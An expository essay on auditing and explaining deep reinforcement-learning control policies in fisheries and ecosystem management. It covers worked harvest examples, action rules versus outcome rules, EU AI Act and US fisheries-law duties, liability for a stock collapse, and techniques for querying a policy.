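# Explaining and auditing deep reinforcement-learning policies in safety-critical control and ecosystem management

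## What a learned control policy is and why it is hard to question

A control policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what a controller observes. A thermostat follows one, and so does a fishery agency that sets next year's catch from this year's survey. Ecologists call the agency's policy a harvest control rule. Deep reinforcement learning produces such a rule without a person writing it. A computer program tries actions, usually in a simulation, receives a score after each one, and adjusts the numbers in a neural network to raise its total score. The finished policy consists of those numbers. Researchers have trained such policies to play Go and StarCraft and to control fusion plasmas, and ecologists have begun to train them to set fishing quotas.

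Someone who did not build the policy, such as a regulator or the scientific adviser to a fishery council, may have to vouch for it. That person has to audit the policy, which means checking whether it meets stated requirements.

### The parts of a control problem

A fishery with one stock contains all the parts. The *state*, s, is everything about the system that bears on what happens next. In the simplest model it is a single number, the tonnes of fish in the water. The *action*, a, is the year's catch. The *reward*, r, is the score for that year, here the tonnes landed. The *policy*, written π, gives an action for each state. The *return* is the total reward over a run of years (an *episode*), usually with later years counting for less:

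return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

An invented example shows how these fit together. Suppose an unfished stock levels off at 1,000 tonnes, and s tonnes left after fishing grow by 0.5 × s × (1 − s/1,000) tonnes by the next year. Growth peaks at 125 tonnes when 500 remain, so a sensible policy catches whatever exceeds 500. If the stock is 620 tonnes this year, the policy takes 120 now and 125 every year after. If a manager took 300 now instead, the remaining 320 tonnes would grow to 429 by the next year. That is below the 500-tonne target, so the policy would allow no catch that year and 51 tonnes the year after. From the fourth year, the stock and the catch would be the same as if the manager had followed the policy from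 the start.

With γ = 0.95, the first three years are worth 352 tonnes under the policy and 346 after the big catch, so taking 120 tonnes has the higher action value. With γ = 0.90, the figures are 334 and 342, so the big catch has the higher value. The fish are the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of γ determined whether a year of overfishing was the better action. An auditor who looks only at the finished policy will not find γ in it.

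Trial and error on a real stock would take centuries and might wipe it out. Developers therefore train on a *simulator*, a program that takes an action and returns the next observation and a reward. Training takes thousands to millions of time steps, according to Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) in *Deep reinforcement learning for conservation decisions*. Many of the algorithms are called "model-free" because they use only the simulator's inputs and outputs, not its equations. The label is slightly misleading, because someone still has to write those equations. *Detecting and attributing the causes of biodiversity change* (2023) likewise notes that reinforcement learning in conservation relies on a broad set of process-based models. An error in the simulator's growth rate passes into the policy, and inspecting the policy alone will not reveal it.

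Real managers also never see the whole state, a condition called *partial observability*. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, simulated walleye, a freshwater fish, in Alberta lakes. The state in their model is 20 numbers, one for each age class. The simulated manager sees only the biomass that a netting survey picks up and, in some runs, the mean weight of the fish, each with a random error of about 10%. Many small fish and a few large ones can give the same biomass reading but call for different catches. The readings can even mislead the manager, because observed biomass at first dips after a year of exceptional breeding. The researchers attribute this dip to survey gear that mostly misses young fish.

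### One line or 4,546 numbers

The policy in the invented example fits on one line:

catch = s − s\* if s is greater than s\*, otherwise 0

Here s\* is the target stock, 500 tonnes. Fisheries scientists call this rule *constant escapement* because the same tonnage escapes the nets in every year of fishing. A reader can see at what stock size the fishery closes, dispute the value of s\*, and be sure that the rule does nothing unexpected at any stock size.

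Lapeyrolerie and colleagues tested how closely a network approaches this rule without being told it. They used a single-stock simulator in which constant escapement is the best possible policy. Over 100 simulated runs, they could not distinguish the trained network's total reward from the optimum. The network correctly stopped all fishing below the target. Above the target, it left somewhat more fish than the optimal policy would, and it deviated most at large stock sizes, which the simulation seldom reached. This error is harmless, but its location should concern an auditor because training corrects a network only in the states the simulator visits, and audits often concern rare states. The researchers could spot the deviation by eye in this case because a policy with one input and one output can be plotted as a curve.

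With more stocks the curve is gone. For a simulated fishery with three interacting species, two of them fished, Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023), in *Pretty darn good control*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, which takes in three stock sizes and sets two harvest rates. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the three stock sizes by weights of its own, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The second layer does the same with the 64 results of the first, and an output layer combines them into the two rates. The count of weights and biases is

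(3 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 2 + 2) = 256 + 4,160 + 130 = 4,546.

The network is tiny by the standards of deep learning, and anyone with the file can print all 4,546 of its parameters. None of them is a growth rate, a target stock or a closure limit, and changing one can shift the harvest rates for many combinations of stock sizes.

A good score also doesn't show how a policy behaves. In the walleye study, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues rewarded total yield and compared several policies over simulated episodes of 1,000 years. A piecewise-linear rule with three tuned parameters scored 253 on average, a network given only biomass scored 250, and a network also given mean weight scored 249, with standard deviations of 23 to 25. Fishing the same fraction every year scored 237. Despite these similar scores, the constant fraction gave steady fishing while the two-input network produced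 pulses of fishing, a difference anglers would notice immediately.

### The argument of Chapman and colleagues

In *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue that people in environmental management are less able to query a learned policy than one derived from a model, so bias and breaches of regulation may stay hidden. They add that the problem grows in systems that have many variables and are hard to identify, meaning that the available data are not enough to determine which model of the system is right.

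Here, querying a policy includes checking how its actions depend on the assumptions behind it, as well as reading the rule. Someone who doubts the growth rate behind the one-line policy can put in another value, recalculate s\* and see how the catch changes, because the derivation connects each assumption to the action. For the network, the only way to trace that connection is to change the simulator, train again and compare how the two networks, each defined by 4,546 numbers, behave.

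A large number of variables makes a policy hard to survey. Written as a table with 1,000 levels for each of three stocks, a policy has a billion entries, and every further variable multiplies that by 1,000. Poor identifiability makes a policy's consequences uncertain, even when the policy itself is easy to survey. An auditor may know exactly how much fishing a policy will allow without knowing whether the fish will survive it, because predicting that requires running the policy against a model of the stock. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues point out that ecological data are often insufficient to distinguish between rival models, and that in some cases no amount of data would be enough.

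The comparison makes the older method look somewhat better than it is. Policies derived from models are easy to query largely because the models are small, and classical optimisation breaks down on big ones. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues acknowledge that learning algorithms find good strategies for problems that used to be intractable, but that these strategies are opaque. In a complex ecosystem, managers must often choose between a legible policy for a simplified problem and an opaque policy for a fuller one. Chapman and colleagues are right that the legible policy is easier to question, but this does not establish that it is safer to follow.

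### What an auditor asks, and what counts as an answer

Three questions tend to run together in complaints about opaque policies.

The walleye study gives an example of a policy whose actions are hard to explain. When only fish older than ten years counted towards the reward, as they might for trophy anglers, the two-input network scored 127 against 96 for the next best policy. But at high biomass it fished less as biomass rose, which the researchers call highly non-intuitive. A reason could be seen in the simulated histories, where the network held off after a big breeding year until those fish were large, and then took about three quarters of the vulnerable stock in a short burst.

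It is hard to establish whether a policy *ever* breaks a rule, because the answer must cover every situation the policy could face. The difficulty also depends on the kind of rule. An auditor can check an *action rule*, such as "No harvest below 200 tonnes", on the policy alone because it concerns only what the policy does. Checking an *outcome rule*, such as "The stock must not collapse", also requires a model of the fish stock.

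A policy can obey every rule, for reasons its developer can explain, and still close the fishery in the years when one group of people most needs it. To detect this, the auditor has to examine how gains and losses are distributed among different people, and check whose catch somebody decided to include in the reward.

Auditors and developers have four kinds of answer to offer, and none of them serves all three questions.

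An *explanation* is an account of why an existing policy makes its decisions. It may be an *attribution*, which scores each input's contribution to a decision, or a description of the future the policy is steering towards. An explanation can be wrong, so its *fidelity*, or how closely it matches what the policy really does, needs a separate check.

*Interpretable design* removes the need for a separate explanation. The developer trains a policy that people can read, such as a short decision tree, or trains a readable *surrogate* to imitate the network. The surrogate becomes the policy if it replaces the network, but if the network still controls the system, it is again uncertain whether the surrogate describes it faithfully.

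*Testing* means running the policy on chosen inputs or through simulated years and counting the outcomes. It is the natural way to find out who is worse off under the policy. A single failure proves that the policy can break a rule, but passing every test does not rule out a breach. If 500 independent simulated episodes pass without one, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 0.6% per episode (the usual 95% bound), and this bound applies only to the conditions the simulator generates.

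A *proof*, which engineers call verification, shows mathematically that a property holds for every state in a stated set. It can establish conclusively that a policy follows an action rule. For an outcome rule, a proof is only as reliable as the model of the system, which is usually the weak point in ecology. A proof also cannot address motives or fairness unless someone has first expressed the concern as a formula.

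### The reply that people and large models are opaque too

One objection to these concerns is that they hold machines to a standard that people don't meet either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics of opaque algorithms overestimate how transparent human deciders are. Experiments on "choice blindness" support this argument. Researchers ask people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then hand them the photograph they rejected. Most do not notice, and go on to give reasons for a choice they never made. Young (2022) reports related work by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. The argument applies to fishery managers too. Adaptive management, the practice of adjusting decisions as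 results come in, also builds judgement from experience, and Chapman and colleagues treat it as a close relative of reinforcement learning.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects the second of the argument's two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders, and the second is that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill's rejection seems right for an audit, because if a manager and a network are equally inscrutable, a council may reasonably want both to be more transparent.

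The argument also omits some differences between managers and networks. Giving a reason commits a person to acting consistently with it. In follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments, people's later choices tended to match the reasons they had made up, and colleagues will object if a manager closes one lake because of low biomass and then opens another with less. An explanation produced after the fact for a network does not constrain the network's later decisions. However, an auditor can test a network on a million hypothetical fish stocks, which would be impractical with a manager.

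In fisheries, the learned policy often competes with a published rule rather than a person's intuition. The default precautionary rule that the Canadian government recommends, as Montealegre-Mora and colleagues implement it, allows no fishing below 40% of a reference biomass, raises the harvest rate linearly between 40% and 80%, and holds it constant above 80%. If we ask a network to be as open to inspection as this rule, we are holding it to the same standard as existing harvest rules.

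Fishery models with over 100 parameters are not uncommon, according to Montealegre-Mora and colleagues, and few people outside the assessment team could say how one of them behaves. But a biologist can compare a parameter such as the natural mortality rate with evidence from tagged fish, whereas no field measurement corresponds to the weight between two hidden units in a neural network. The fishery model is also usually used only to test the management rule. In *management strategy evaluation*, the standard procedure, analysts write down a few candidate rules and simulate each of them, so the chosen rule is short enough to read even if the model is hard to understand. Deep reinforcement learning replaces that short rule with a neural network.

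### How the surveys sort the explanation methods

Research on explaining such policies is called explainable reinforcement learning, and surveys divide it differently. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group methods into four families. Three find what mattered, whether the inputs behind a decision, the moments in an episode that affected the result, or the training data that shaped the policy, and the fourth makes the policy itself readable. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers first by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action) and then by how they explain it. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, divide the field into explanations of the agent's model, the reward, the state and the task, and criticize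 an earlier scheme for letting the same method fall into two categories. Most of the surveys also distinguish *intrinsic* methods, where the policy is readable as built, from *post-hoc* methods, which explain a finished policy from outside. Sorting by what is explained is probably the most useful for an auditor, because an explanation of why a policy set one quota is not evidence about how it will set the next. None of these schemes sorts methods by whether their explanations are true. Cheng and colleagues describe the common check, which is to remove the inputs or moments that an explanation marks as critical and see whether the policy's performance drops.

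## Turning legal duties into questions a policy can be tested on

How good an explanation has to be depends on who is entitled to one, which is largely a matter of law. Auditors can rarely test a neural network directly against legal wording. "Sufficiently transparent" comes with no test, and "overfishing" refers to deaths in a fish stock that nobody can count. An auditor therefore has to work out, for each duty, which question would determine whether the policy complies.

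### Three duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies AI systems by risk and applies most of its duties to high-risk systems. Three of its articles affect whether people can question a control policy.

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 13 sets out what the *provider*, who develops a system, owes the *deployer*, who uses it. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Most of the article lists what the instructions must contain, including the accuracy the provider found in testing and any "known or foreseeable circumstance" that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The instructions must also include information that helps to explain an output, but only "where applicable". A provider could probably meet much of Article 13 with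 an opaque network and a thorough test report.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system while it runs. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, resist trusting it automatically, override it, and halt it "in a safe state". An engineer can usually specify a safe state for a water pump, but it is less obvious what one would be for a policy that sets fishing quotas. If the agency switches the policy off in March, last year's quota may stay in force, which could be the worst choice available if the stock is falling. An auditor should find out what happens to the catch after the policy is switched off.

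Of the three, only Article 86 gives a right to the people affected by a decision. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on a high-risk system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article excludes critical infrastructure, so a householder would have no claim under it if a high-risk controller cut off their water. The right also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides it. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, takes that other law to be chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation. That regulation concerns decisions about individuals, so it might cover an algorithm that allots quota to a named skipper, but it is unlikely to cover one that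 sets the total catch for a stock.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems already in use are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private operator with an adaptive policy would need to know whether annual retraining on new survey data counts as a significant change.

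As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind anyone. Article 86 is in a chapter that has applied since August, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the right it grants probably has little effect before then. The technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one standard so far, on quality management. There is no agreed measure of whether a control network is "sufficiently transparent."

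### Fisheries, forests and reserves are not on the list

Annex III names eight areas, among them education, employment, law enforcement and border control. Critical infrastructure is the closest to ecosystem management and covers "safety components" in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These are included because a failure may endanger life and health on a large scale (*Recital 55*). Annex III does not list fisheries, forestry or reserve management, so a European agency could let a network set its cod quota without having to meet any of the three articles above. This would be true even if the stock collapsed, because the amended definition of a safety component refers to the health and safety of "persons or property".

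Running a hydropower dam can involve both safety-critical control and ecosystem management. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* describes a dam on the Tallapoosa River in the United States, whose managers spent nearly a decade choosing among four flow strategies to balance power, recreation and river species. Suppose a European operator trained a network to run such a dam. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines set three conditions: the system must be a safety component, it must serve one of the listed sectors, and a government must have designated the operator as a "critical entity". The guidelines exclude systems that only optimise performance or cost.

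The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page show how narrow this is. A system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water counts as high-risk, but one that forecasts imbalances in the power grid does not, because its link to harm is not direct, even though the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council widened the scope somewhat by adding a paragraph under which any system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if it was built for optimisation. On that reading, the dam network is probably high-risk if a bad release could flood a campsite, but probably not if it could only dry out a spawning ground.

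High-risk status would not require an outside auditor either. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve external assessment bodies, so the provider of a water controller assesses its own compliance. For European ecosystem policies, the requirements worth auditing therefore come mostly from fisheries, water and nature law, which predate the technology and apply whether a person or a neural network makes the decision.

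### Catch limits and reasons in American law

One example is the Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act, the main federal fisheries statute in the United States. Since its 2006 amendments, the Act has required fishery management plans to include a mechanism for setting annual catch limits "at a level such that overfishing does not occur". It defines overfishing as fishing at a rate that jeopardises the stock's capacity to produce its maximum sustainable yield on a continuing basis. Regional councils develop the limits and may not exceed the level that their own scientific committees recommend.

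An auditor can compare a quota with the committee's figure using only the two numbers, but checking that overfishing does not occur requires estimates of how many fish there are, how fast they reproduce and how many the fleet will kill.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court rejected the fisheries service's 1999 quota for summer flounder because, by the service's own analysis, it had at most an 18% chance of keeping fishing mortality to the target. The court held that the chance had to be at least 50%. Under the service's later guidelines, where scientists can calculate the probability that a recommended catch would cause overfishing, that probability may not exceed 50% and should be lower. With these thresholds, an analyst who has a model of the stock can compute whether a proposed catch meets the duty to "prevent overfishing."

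Courts review an agency's reasons under a separate statute, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires them to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Magnuson-Stevens applies that standard to fishery regulations. In *State Farm* (1983), a case about car safety rules, the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. Under *Chenery* (1943), an agency can defend a decision only on the grounds it gave when it acted.

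*Chenery* limits how an agency can use post-hoc explanation methods. If an agency adopts a network's quota without stating reasons and is then sued, its lawyers cannot defend the quota with an attribution map they produced for the trial. The agency would have to generate the explanation before setting the quota and adopt it as its own reason.

An agency could also write that it follows the network because the network kept the risk of overfishing below 30% in simulations across four stock models. Courts let agencies rely on predictive models if they explain the models' assumptions and methods. Simulated performance supports the choice of policy, but it doesn't explain why this year's quota is 400 tonnes and not 500. No line of cases settles whether such a reason is enough. I can only guess, but the performance-based reason looks stronger when the agency adopts the whole policy in advance,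 as it would a published harvest control rule, than when it consults the network each year and defends the answer.

### What detailed explanation requirements look like

Aviation guidance spells out what an explanation must do in more detail than either body of law does. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the AI Act leaves aircraft to their own regulator, but the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in 2024.

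The guidance separates explanation for a system's users from explanation for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. For pilots and controllers, the applicant has to establish which outputs need explaining, how much detail suits the user's task and expertise, and when the explanation should arrive given the time pressure. The applicant must also show that the explanation is valid. For engineers and investigators, the applicant documents the explanation methods and makes sure the system records its operating data. The system also has to monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for.

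Most of this applies readily to a fishery. A council that sets a quota in October for a January opening has time to read twenty pages, but an official who must close a fishery within two days needs a few lines. The input monitor would flag a lake whose combination of biomass and mean fish weight is unlike any in the training simulations. However, the 2024 guidance covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, leaving out reinforcement learning and systems that keep learning in use. An auditor can still use its questions, but answering them does not certify the policy.

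Some of these duties require reasons and others require evidence of performance, and a file that satisfies one kind may not help satisfy the other.

| Duty | What would satisfy it | Question for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Mostly documented performance | Does the test report cover the conditions in which accuracy drops? |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Working human control | In a trial with bad recommendations, how often do staff override them? |
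| AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons, for the person affected | Can the deployer state the main elements of this decision so that the person could contest them? |
| Magnuson-Stevens catch limits | Documented performance | Is the quota within the committee's figure, and how likely is overfishing? |
| Administrative Procedure Act | Reasons, at the time of the decision | Does the record connect the data to the choice? |
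| Aviation guidance | Both | Has the developer shown that the explanation matches what the system does? |

### Action rules and outcome rules

The two Magnuson-Stevens checks correspond to an action rule and an outcome rule. Written formally, an action rule requires that, for every observation o in a stated set,

if C(o) holds, then π(o) must lie in A(o)

where C is the condition that triggers the rule and A(o) is the set of permitted actions. The formula contains no growth rate and no future year.

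An outcome rule puts a ceiling on a probability:

P(bad event within T years, under policy π and model M) ≤ α

Besides the model M, the auditor now needs a time horizon T and a tolerated risk α. The law seldom specifies all three. In *Daley*, the court set α (at most a 50% chance of missing the target) but left the choice of model to the agency.

Take an invented statute: "No harvest shall take place when the stock is below 200 tonnes." It looks like an action rule, but as written nobody can apply it, because a manager never sees the stock, only an estimate. The usual repair is to rewrite the condition: if *estimated* biomass is below the limit, harvest is zero. For a network that receives a biomass estimate b and a mean fish weight w, the test becomes

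for every b below 200 and every w in the plausible range, π(b, w) = 0.

The clause about w is easy to forget, but an auditor who tried only average weights would miss the breach if a network closed the fishery at 190 tonnes when the fish were small and opened it when they were large. The equals sign can also cause trouble, because some networks have a smooth output that approaches zero without reaching it. The auditor may have to agree a tolerance with the agency, say half a tonne, or ask the developer to round small catches down to zero. The auditor can then test the policy on a fine grid of readings, or use proof methods to cover all possible readings at once.

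A policy that passes this test perfectly can still break the statute as first written. Suppose the policy allows fishing whenever the estimated biomass is 200 tonnes or more, and the estimate equals the true biomass multiplied by (1 + e), where e is a normally distributed random error with mean zero. The fishery then opens illegally whenever the true biomass is below 200 tonnes but the estimate is 200 or more.

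| True biomass (tonnes) | Chance of opening, 10% error | Chance of opening, 30% error |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.6% | 20% |
| 170 | 4% | 28% |
| 180 | 13% | 36% |
| 190 | 30% | 43% |

The percentages in the headings are standard deviations. If the errors were independent from year to year, then with the smaller error, a stock that stayed at 180 tonnes for five years would have about an even chance of at least one illegal season.

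The agency can respond by closing the fishery at a higher estimate. To keep the chance of a wrongful opening at or below 5% for every stock under 200 tonnes, the threshold has to rise to

200 × (1 + 1.645 × 0.10) ≈ 233 tonnes

or to 299 tonnes if the error is 30%. The fishers pay for this margin. With a threshold of 233 and an error of 10%, a stock of 250 tonnes, well above the legal limit, would still face closure about one year in four. Whether that is a fair price is for the agency to decide, and a developer who buries the margin in a reward function has made the decision for it.

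The calculation also assumes that the errors average out. If the survey gear overestimates the stock by 15% every year, a true stock of 180 tonnes is recorded as about 207 tonnes, and the fishery opens in 63% of years under the original threshold. The auditor would have to examine the survey to find this bias, because nothing in the network would reveal it.

A policy can obey the action rule and still fail to keep the stock healthy, even when the stock is measured perfectly. Consider a policy that takes a quarter of the stock each year, but nothing when the stock is below 200 tonnes. In the invented fishery from the previous section, which has a growth rate of 0.5, this policy reduces an unfished stock of 1,000 tonnes to about 444 tonnes, where it stabilises. At a growth rate of 0.3, the stock falls below 200 tonnes in the sixteenth year. The policy obeys the action rule in both cases. If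 the statute also required the stock to stay above 200 tonnes, the policy would comply at the higher growth rate but not at the lower one, so the auditor would need evidence of how fast the stock grows.

Agencies therefore have a reason to prefer action rules, which they can check quickly, even though the public has reason to care more about outcomes. An action rule is worth checking only if someone has shown, on a credible range of models, that following it tends to produce the outcome the law is meant to achieve.

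### Who answers for a collapse

In *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022) consider a stock that collapses after an agency has followed a learned rule for ten years, and doubt that the law could assign blame. A negligence claim against the developer would require showing that the harm was a foreseeable result of careless conduct. But a learned policy changes with the environment and the rewards it encounters, so it depends on influences outside the developer's control. The developer could blame those influences, and a court might find the collapse unforeseeable.

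The argument is strongest for a policy that keeps learning after deployment. It is much weaker for one that the developer trained in a simulator and then froze, as ecologists have mostly done so far. In that case, the developer chose the simulator, the reward and when to stop training, and the policy did not learn from real fish populations.

Foreseeability in negligence law also usually concerns the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a British case, workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in and was burned in the resulting explosion. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns are a foreseeable result of unattended lamps, so the House of Lords held the employer liable. Collapse is likewise a foreseeable result of overfishing, so a developer could hardly escape liability by showing that nobody could have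 predicted which combination of weights would permit it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 also partly addresses continued learning. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and lists the ability to continue learning among the factors a court considers when deciding whether a product is defective. However, it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, which do not include a fishing community's lost income.

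Proving cause would be harder than proving foreseeability. A stock can collapse because the water warmed, because boats landed more than their quota, or because the survey was wrong. Chapman and colleagues note that negligence cases over environmental damage were already ambiguous when the defendants were people and companies. Suing the agency for damages may also fail because American law generally shields federal agencies from such claims over discretionary policy choices, and setting a quota looks like one. A more realistic remedy is a court order setting aside the catch limit, but this helps only if someone sues before the stock collapses.

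So the agency that signs the catch limit has to defend it, whoever wrote the software, while the developer's liability depends largely on its contract with the agency and on what it knew. An audit also has legal consequences, because if its report shows the stock falling below 200 tonnes at a growth rate of 0.3, and field data cannot rule out 0.3, neither the developer nor the agency can later claim that the decline was a surprise. A developer who skips the test can still be liable, since negligence also covers what a competent developer should have found out, and this result takes only sixteen lines of arithmetic.

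A policy that updates itself in use makes that record harder to keep. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* raises the question of how anyone could meaningfully oversee such a policy. An audit of the version that ran in March is weak evidence about the version that sets October's quota. Chapman and colleagues recommend that developers document how they tuned and trained a policy, because outsiders often can't afford to repeat the training. For a fishery, that would mean keeping the simulator, the reward function and the exact weights behind each year's quota for at least as long as the stock could take to collapse.

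## Querying the policy directly

If the developer has kept the weights behind this year's quota, an auditor can start by querying the policy directly. The auditor enters a stock size, records the catch the policy sets, changes the stock size and repeats. The auditor doesn't need a theory of how the network works. Members of the public can also query some policies. Stockminnow, a web tool for managing the endangered Rio Grande silvery minnow, gives a learned policy's recommendations for each spring and autumn. The spring recommendation is how many fish to raise, based on recent catch data and river-flow forecasts, and the autumn recommendation is how to divide them among three stretches of river.

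Each query has to use the same form and units as the inputs the policy receives in use. A network trained on stock sizes scaled from 0 to 1 will return a harvest rate for an input of 620 without warning. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* lists units of measurement among the small details to which learned policies overfit.

### How the number of queries grows

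For a policy with one input, 51 evenly spaced stock sizes cover the range in steps of 2%, which is enough to draw a good curve. With three inputs, a full grid takes 51³ = 132,651 queries. The times below assume a million queries per second, a reasonable speed for a small network.

| Inputs | Queries at 51 levels each | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | under a second |
| 3 | 132,651 | under a second |
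| 5 | 345 million | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3,800 years |
| 20 | 1.4 × 10³⁴ | 30 billion times the age of the universe |

Each extra input multiplies the number of queries by 51, so faster computers hardly help. The number of queries depends on how many readings the policy receives, which can be much smaller than the number of variables in the ecosystem. The walleye policy, for example, receives at most two readings, so 2,601 queries cover it.

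When a full grid would take too many queries, an auditor can query states at random. The 95% bound for simulated episodes also applies here, so if a million random queries find no breach, the breach rate is at most about three states per million, regardless of the number of inputs. But the chance of finding a particular fault depends on the number of inputs. Suppose the policy misbehaves only when every input falls within a particular tenth of its range. With three inputs, that region is a thousandth of the whole, and random queries will soon hit it. With 20 inputs, it is one part in 10²⁰, and they almost certainly never will.

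### Slices, projections and visited states

A *slice* varies one input and holds the others fixed. With 51 values per input, one slice for each of 20 inputs takes 1,020 queries, and a 51 × 51 grid for each of the 190 pairs takes fewer than 500,000 in total. A slice can miss how the policy's response to one input depends on the others. Suppose a policy closes a fishery when the fish stock is below 0.5 if predators are scarce, but only below 0.3 if they are abundant. A slice with predators at their average level shows one threshold between 0.3 and 0.5, but not that the threshold changes with predator abundance.

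A *projection* plots the action against one input while the others vary. If the harvest rate at a stock size of 0.4 ranges from zero to 30%, something else affects it, and the auditor can colour the points by a second input to see whether that is the cause. With 20 inputs, there are 19 to try. Averaging the harvest rates at each stock size makes the plot tidier but much less informative, because a mean of 15% could come from a policy that always takes 15% or from one that takes nothing half the time and 30% otherwise.

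The auditor can also run the policy in a simulator and examine its actions in the states it reaches. This avoids wasting queries on impossible states, such as a lake with thousands of ten-year-old walleye that had no nine-year-olds the year before. But the policy influences which states it reaches. If it keeps the stock high in every simulated year, the auditor won't see what it would do at low stock, even though disease or a bad survey could leave a real fishery there.

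A policy can also be queried with states from historical records. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues gave their single-stock policy the estimated sizes of the Argentine hake stock from 1986 to 2014, a period of marked decline. In most years the policy recommended much less fishing than took place, and it eventually recommended closing the fishery. However, each recommendation was based on that year's estimated stock, and following the first one would have changed the stock in the second year. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot know whether the stock would have recovered.

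### The three-species fishery

In the fishery study behind the 4,546-parameter network, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues combined these techniques. Two fish species, X and Y, compete with each other, and a third, Z, eats both. Without fishing, the yearly changes in the three populations are:

change in X = r_X·X(1 − X/K_X) − βZX²/(c² + X²) − c_XY·XY

change in Y = r_Y·Y(1 − Y/K_Y) − DβZY²/(c² + Y²) − c_XY·XY

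change in Z = [b(X + DY) − d]·Z

each with a random shock added. In the first two lines, the first term is growth that levels off as the stock nears its carrying capacity K, the second is predation and the third is competition. The last line makes Z grow when prey is plentiful and shrink when it is scarce. The researchers set both growth rates and both carrying capacities to 1, b and d to 0.1, and D, the predator's relative preference for Y, to 1.1.

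They built four models of increasing difficulty:

| Model | Species | Fished | Growth rate of X | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, with a constant predator | X | constant | The network finds a constant-escapement rule, and constant mortality does considerably worse |
| 2 | X, Y, Z | X | constant | All the policies perform similarly |
| 3 | X, Y, Z | X and Y | constant | The network does best, and constant mortality beats constant escapement |
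| 4 | X, Y, Z | X and Y | falling | Same order as in Model 3 |

Constant mortality means catching the same fraction of the stock every year. In Model 4, a simple stand-in for climate change, the growth rate of X declines steadily for a century and then stays put:

r_X(t) = 1 − t/200 up to year 100, and 1/2 after that.

The network's only inputs are the exact sizes of the three stocks. It receives neither the year nor the growth rate, so it sets the same harvest for the same stock sizes in year 5 and year 150, although X grows about half as fast by then.

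An episode lasts 200 years, or until any species falls to 0.05, which the researchers count as a near-extinction. Unfished populations range from about 0.5 to 1. For Models 3 and 4, the researchers tuned each of the older rules by trying 51 × 51 pairs of settings, with 100 episodes for each pair. Training the network took 30 to 60 minutes. They then ran 100 evaluation episodes with each finished policy. In Model 4, many episodes ended early under the older rules, but few did under the network. Lowering the constant harvest rates prevented most collapses but reduced the catch considerably.

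Most episodes that ended early did so because the unfished predator, Z, fell to the near-extinction limit. The equation for Z suggests why. With the study's values, Z shrinks whenever X + 1.1Y is less than 1. If fishing holds the prey populations X and Y at 0.4 each, Z loses 1.6% a year, and a predator population of 0.7 reaches the limit after about 164 years, even without bad luck. A harvest rule that ignores Z cannot react to this decline. The network receives Z as an input, and in a sample episode it reduced fishing on both prey species as Z fell.

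So the comparison partly measures the value of an extra piece of information. A hand-written rule that closed the fishery when predators became scarce might have achieved much of the gain, but the study did not test one. It also left out, for simplicity, the piecewise-linear rules common in American fisheries.

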